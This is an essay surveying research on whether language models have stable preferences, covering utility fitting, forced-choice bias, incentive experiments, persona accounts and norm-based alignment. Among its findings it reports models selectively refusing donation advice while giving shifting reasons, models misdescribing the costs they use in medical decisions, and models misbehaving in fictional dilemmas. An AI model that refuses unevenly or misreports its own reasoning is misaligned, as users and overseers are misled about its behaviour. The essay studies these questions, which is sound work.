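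Ajayi and colleagues also found that pass rates for models without reasoning varied by subject, from about 40 per cent for religion and personal freedom to 68 per cent for life and species. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. But only one ladder concerned religion, three concerned personal freedom and four concerned life and species, so these differences may come from a few oddly worded outcomes.

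The pass rate of 41 per cent shows that a ranking of the original outcomes doesn't reliably predict what the model will choose when one of them gets slightly better. It doesn't mean that 59 per cent of the model's preferences are incoherent.

### Favouring a letter

The order of the options can decide a model's answer. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever one was A. When they raised the sum to $10,000 it always took the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000 it always took the car. They infer that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. In support, they show that averaging over both orders makes the fitted function predict held-out choices much better.

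Averaging would also help if the model slightly preferred the car but its bias towards "A" outweighed that preference, because averaging removes the bias. Or the model might have no settled way to compare the two, like Ruth with her jobs in Oslo and Lyon. We could look for such a gap in its ranking by trying more amounts. If GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders for every sum from $2,000 to $5,000, it couldn't be indifferent in all those cases, because then $2,000 and $5,000 would have to be equally good. Either its ranking would have a gap or the bias would be outweighing some of its preferences.

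The question format matters for the claim that the larger models have complete preferences. A question that accepts only "A" or "B" forces the model to choose, even if it has no ranking of the two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues measure completeness by how decisive and stable the answers are, which is reasonable evidence, but a model can be decisive just because no other answer is allowed.

### Letting a model decline to choose

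*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them reply that two values were equally important or that it depended. The models gave one of these neutral replies in at least 48 per cent of the comparisons, and some did so almost every time.

The researchers then compared these rankings with the models' choices in 3,000 written dilemmas, where the models had to pick a side. When Llama 3.1 405B also had to pick a side in the abstract comparisons, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. When it could be neutral in those comparisons and the researchers ignored its neutral replies, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Many of the forced answers had apparently obscured a clearer ranking in the rest. When models could be neutral about the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero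 or below for many of them, because too few decisive answers remained.

These rates shouldn't be applied to choices between objects such as kayaks and coffee mugs. Whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the case, so "it depends" is a sensible reply. Developers may also have trained models not to take sides on moral questions, so a neutral reply could reflect that training rather than a gap in the model's ranking. Someone could test this by asking the same model about harmless pairs, such as two kinds of boat, and allowing the same neutral replies.

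Mahajan and colleagues also warn that forced choices make answers very sensitive to framing. They cite, among other work, *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), in which Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell question the reliability of tests of language models' cultural values. If a model's answers depend on how a survey is set up, a consistent ranking from one version may not hold in another.

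To check for this, Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request, replaced the labels A and B with others, and put the questions after long stretches of software code. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the original ones. However, they ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Even with a strong correlation across hundreds of outcomes, many pairs of outcomes with similar utilities could switch order.

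### Which choices the ranking covers

The consistency that researchers have shown is mostly statistical. When a capable model chooses between two brief descriptions, and researchers average out the effect of their order, its answers about some pairs predict its answers about most others. The predictions are best for outcomes that differ greatly. Wang's experiments extend this result to broad kinds of question and to work that the model then has to do. The evidence for a stable ranking is much weaker for close pairs, small improvements and questions that a model tends to avoid answering.

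A model with a very consistent ranking may still give a different one when told to play another role. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted a utility function to each set of answers. The functions for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. Without such an instruction, the model may be giving the ranking of the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play. A good fit to those answers doesn't show how much of that ranking would remain in another role.

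## Language models at work: does the ranking or the role drive what they do?

A language model's ranking of outcomes matters more if it affects how the model does its work. GPT-5.4 mini ranks saving 60 giant pandas far above saving one king cobra. If it also translated less carefully when the fee went towards saving cobras, the ranking would be driving its behaviour, and its users would have reason to worry. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such effects in seven models.

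### Promising a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman first used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit utility functions to each model's choices between outcomes. The outcomes were lives saved among various nationalities, religions and animal species, and a range of political policies. On average, the functions predicted 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back.

Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's piece won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in that outcome, which was from the top third of the model's own ranking in one and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which piece was better, or called a tie, without seeing what the sponsor had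 promised.

The table shows the result, along with four comparisons that help to interpret it. The percentages leave out ties.

| One prompt | The other prompt | Wins for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Outcome the model ranks high | Health care at a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% |
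| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

Promising a model an outcome it ranked high rather than low made no detectable difference. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage, and a wider gap between the two outcomes' utilities didn't reliably help. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference either.

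When the prompt told the models to try hard, the judges found the work better in 25 of the 28 combinations, although both prompts in each pair promised the same hospital funding. The incident reports, for instance, became about 66 words longer, and a separate model rated their proposed remedies as more concrete. The models could therefore do better work, and the judges could detect it, but the models didn't improve when the sponsor offered an outcome they ranked high.

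The experiment rules out a strong incentive on these tasks, but it could have missed a slight one. The judges picked a winner in only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs. Out of every 100 pairs, they called about 54 ties, preferred the piece written for the high-ranked outcome in about 24, and preferred the other piece in about 22. At the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval, the last two figures would be about 25 and 21.

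The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. Zhou and Ackerman can point out that harmful outcomes made the work worse, which shows that the models took the promise into account. But it doesn't show that they believed it. A model that has learned not to help with harmful projects might write a worse essay even for a sponsor it takes to be fictional, just as it might refuse to help a fictional poisoner.

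Suppose a model assigns a utility of −10 to a harmful project, 0 to no project and 10 to saving a thousand people. If it worked harder for outcomes with more utility, it would do worse than usual for the harmful project and better than usual for saving the thousand people. The models did worse than usual when the outcome was harmful, but no better than usual when it was good. A rule against helping with harm would produce this pattern, since it gives no reason to work harder for a good cause. A utility function that affects effort only when utility is negative would also produce it, but we would be adding that condition after seeing the results.

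Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences that look misaligned in forced choices are not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable for effort on writing tasks. However, they left out the latest frontier models because of the cost, and a ranking could affect what a model recommends even if it doesn't affect how hard the model works.

### Advice, refusals and right answers

Models' rankings carry over most clearly to their recommendations. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five models from two companies for *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They asked each model to compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs, and separately to rank 36 of them. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

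The researchers then asked the models, in new conversations, which of two recipients a user should give money to. Each model's advice closely followed its own ranking, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When they asked how to divide $100,000 among the 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The researchers did not tell the models to act on their preferences in either task.

The models often declined to give this advice, and they declined more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low. Three models also gave different reasons depending on the recipient. When they declined to advise on the recipients they ranked highest, they nearly always said that giving was a personal decision. They gave that reason in only 51 to 61 per cent of refusals about the recipients they ranked lowest. A user who gets such a refusal cannot tell that the model might have answered the same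 question about another charity.

Still, "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are similar questions. A model trained on many admiring articles about a charity may name it in reply to both, even if nothing like a goal guides its answers. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the model to give its own view. To show that the ranking drives the advice, researchers would have to change the ranking and see whether the advice changed too. Slama and colleagues suggest such experiments but haven't done them.

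They also tested whether models do better work for recipients they prefer. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and each correct answer was supposed to help a user win money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred. In one of them, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A third model tended to do worse for recipients it preferred, and the other two showed no clear pattern.

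On longer tasks that required web searches or programming, preferences made no significant difference. The researchers used only ten recipients per model for these tasks, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results. Developers train models heavily to be helpful, and this may outweigh any preference about who benefits. Or the preferences may be loose associations that were never strong enough to affect much besides opinions. The first explanation is more worrying because the preferences could reappear in a model with less of this training, or in a task where it is unclear what being helpful requires.

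### Generous in questionnaires, selfish in games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) found a larger gap between what models choose in standard tests and what they do in games. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, they gave three models 15 sets of one-off choices, including allocations like Andreoni and Miller's. The models then played three games with a partner whose strategy they knew.

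In one of the games, each player gets 10 tokens a round and can contribute some to a common project. Suppose that each token a player contributes returns 0.6 tokens to that player and 0.8 to the partner. Contributing a token then costs the player 0.4. If a model gives its partner's money a weight of a and its own a weight of 1 − a, contributing a token changes its utility by

0.8a − 0.4(1 − a) = 1.2a − 0.4

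It should therefore contribute everything if *a* is above one third and nothing if *a* is below one third. In the one-off choices, all three models gave their partner's money about the same weight as their own, which puts *a* near 0.5. In the games, *a* was close to zero. The full utility function also includes inequality and effects on the environment, and the models gave less weight to the environment in the games too.

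Bad planning could make a generous player look selfish, so Abels and colleagues included random errors, short-sightedness and a tendency to repeat the previous move in their model of the players. They also looked separately at the last round, when there are no later rounds to plan for, and the language models still earned more for themselves than their one-off choices predicted.

One of the other two games involved contributing enough to avoid a shared loss, and the other involved using a common resource without exhausting it. A function fitted to one game and applied to another without refitting still usually predicted the models' moves at least as well as assuming that the models perfectly pursued the priorities in their instructions.

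Those instructions came from another part of the experiment, in which the researchers told the models what to care about. The fitted value of a in the games averaged 0.05 when the models were told to care only about their own money and 0.93 when they were told to care only about their partner's. A few sentences could therefore turn a selfish player into a generous one. But when the models were told to care only about the environment, its weight was about 0.99 in the game about avoiding a loss and only 0.42 in the game about a common resource.

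One possible reason for the gap between the one-off choices and the games is that the models treated "player" as a role. People who give generously to charity may still try to bankrupt their friends at Monopoly. Abels and colleagues described each game in only one way, so they can't tell whether the models would have shared more if the same payoffs had been described as those of two neighbours looking after a well.

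### Deciding who is ill

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, fitted preferences directly to the kind of decision they wanted to understand. Four models, counting two settings of GPT-5 separately, read patients' details and either decided whether each patient had a certain condition or deferred the decision. The researchers separately asked the models how likely the condition was, then worked out which utilities would best explain the decisions.

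Suppose the penalty is 5 for missing an illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.4 for deferring. If a patient has a 10 per cent chance of being ill, the expected penalty is 0.9 for saying "ill" and 0.5 for saying "well", so deferring is best. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected penalty for saying "well" falls to 0.25, so saying "well" is best.

The fitted costs matched between 61 and 82 per cent of a model's decisions, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the models what costs they were using, the answers matched only 24 to 60 per cent. The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers derived them from the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, and any function with a low enough cost of deferring will match that pattern. Even so, a hospital that relied on a model's own description of its priorities would often be wrong about what the model would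 do.

The fitted costs also changed when they shouldn't have. When the researchers included the model's own probability estimate in the prompt, the model deferred less, which raised the fitted cost of deferring. The model had worked out that estimate from the same patient's details, so the prompt gave it no new information. Perhaps the models don't normally work out a probability before they decide, and seeing one changes how they decide. If so, the costs fitted to their original decisions partly reflect the absence of a stated probability.

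Yamin and colleagues then told the models what costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too much, and sometimes they moved the wrong way. To predict how much each instruction would improve the decisions, they assumed that the model would adopt the new costs completely. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when they instead used costs fitted to the decisions the model made after the instruction, but those costs were not available in advance.

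### Playing a character

In these studies, a fitted utility function predicts new choices best when they resemble the ones it was fitted to. For example, a function fitted to a model's preferences helps predict its advice, and one fitted to its play in one game helps predict its play in another. Such functions are little help in predicting how well a model will write. Some researchers think this is because a model's behaviour depends mainly on the character it is playing.

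Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made an influential version of this argument in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). In their example, a model playing Twenty Questions says it has thought of an object. If the user gives up and regenerates the answer several times, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. It was producing what someone who had thought of an object might say, without having chosen one itself.

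Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to today's assistants. Before a language model becomes an assistant, it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and so learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Further training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users are in effect talking to that character. *The persona selection model*, a shorter account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of Claude telling employees that it would bring them snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The blazer fits the role of a friendly office colleague, and a ranking of outcomes doesn't help explain it.

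Richard Ngo gives identity a similar part in choosing goals, though he writes about intelligent agents in general. In *On Goal-Models*, he contrasts a utility function, which scores every possible state of the world, with an architect's idea of a cathedral. The architect keeps moving the building towards that ideal but may not know how to score the cathedrals that fall short of it. Ngo suggests that people choose such goals to fit their idea of themselves, such as "I'm a good person". He admits that the theory is still undeveloped.

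A role can explain differences that a fixed ranking of outcomes can't. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the sponsor promised the same thing whether the prompt called the model "skilled" or "world-class", so the ranking gave the model no reason to write better in one case. But a model playing a world-class essayist would write better than one playing a skilled essayist. A role can also explain why the models were indifferent to what the sponsor funded, since we expect a professional translator to take the same care for every client. Sen's garden-party guest similarly cared about how a guest should behave as well as which chair she got.

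These explanations are a little too easy to make up. If the models had worked harder for pandas than for cobras, we could have said that the Assistant is the sort of character who loves pandas. To test the role account, we have to describe the character before seeing what it does, as we had to with Ruth's rule about the last apple. "World-class" may also have worked as a mild instruction to try hard, in which case we don't need a character to explain the result.

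Someone who believes in stable preferences can also reply that a character largely consists of such preferences. If the Assistant cares about honesty and its users' interests in every conversation, a utility function that includes those concerns may predict its behavior very well. Lee and colleagues (2025), cited by Slama and colleagues, found that models' values stayed much the same under a variety of persona instructions. That is hard to reconcile with the large changes that Abels's instructions produced, or with the different rankings that Mazeika's model gave when playing different politicians. The results may differ because some instructions told the model more about what to value than others did.

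Anthropic's *Persona vectors* also describes patterns of activity in a model's neural network that control its character traits. This makes it harder to dismiss the Assistant as just a way of talking, but it isn't evidence for roles over preferences, since a trait that stays active could keep a preference stable.

The two accounts' predictions differ most when the role changes. Suppose a company uses a model as an assistant and then tells it to negotiate with suppliers. A ranking fitted to its answers as an assistant may predict that it will split the gains fairly. Someone who thinks the model is playing a character will consider how it understands a negotiator's job, and may predict that it will drive a hard bargain. If the model splits the gains fairly in every job the company gives it, the ranking holds across those roles. *The Persona Selection Model*, which supports the role account,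 leaves room for this result by expressing uncertainty about how completely that account explains what assistants do.

### Norms instead of preferences

If a model's behaviour depends on its role, developers might do better to decide how someone in that role should act than to copy people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role rather than people's preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

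Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers already do something like this but misdescribe it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that score well. The raters usually judge how well an answer follows instructions or avoids harm, although developers often say that the process teaches the model human preferences. A rater who hates limericks, for example, can still recognise a good one. Because the scores measure how good an answer is of its kind, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against using them as a guide to what people want in other situations.

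By Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standards, a good assistant doesn't simply satisfy the user. If Ruth asks for help choosing between the jobs in Oslo and Lyon, a good assistant will help her understand the choice and leave the decision to her, without pretending to know which job is better for her. If an angry user wants to hurt someone, it may try to talk him out of it and may refuse to help. Other people can also help set the standards. Most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto.

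One objection is that the norms may be bad. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that social norms, like group preferences, can encode exclusion, domination or harm. This is a problem for the role of an assistant, since people have often expected servants to obey without question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that many norms are oppressive, and use this as an argument against taking people's preferences at face value. They answer that people must be able to agree to the standards, and that those most exposed to a harm should sometimes have more say about it. This is sensible, but it makes the proposal depend on who takes part in the negotiation and what happens when they disagree.

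Norms also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises current training for giving models a fixed set of preferences while users and the world keep changing. A model trained on this year's standards for assistants would have the same problem unless its developer kept revising those standards.

### Learning the answers or the reasons

Even if everyone agreed on a standard, a developer would still have to make it drive the model's behaviour. A model could pass every test by learning what correct answers look like, much as the CoinRun program reached the coin by learning to run to the right.

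Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways of training older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). One test put the models in fictional dilemmas in which they could misbehave. Training on similar dilemmas improved their test scores but not their results on separate audits. Training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalised better. It reduced their misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from resisting temptation. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why.

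Practice on similar cases apparently taught the models how to handle that kind of case, while practice in giving advice taught them something they could use elsewhere. This is the best evidence here that training can give a model something like an internalised standard, but it doesn't show what form the standard takes. The models may have learned reasons that they now apply to themselves, or they may have learned to play the kind of character who gives good advice and would be ashamed not to follow it. Researchers could test this by telling such a model to play a ruthless businessman and giving it the same dilemmas. If it misbehaved again, the standard would belong to the character it had been playing.
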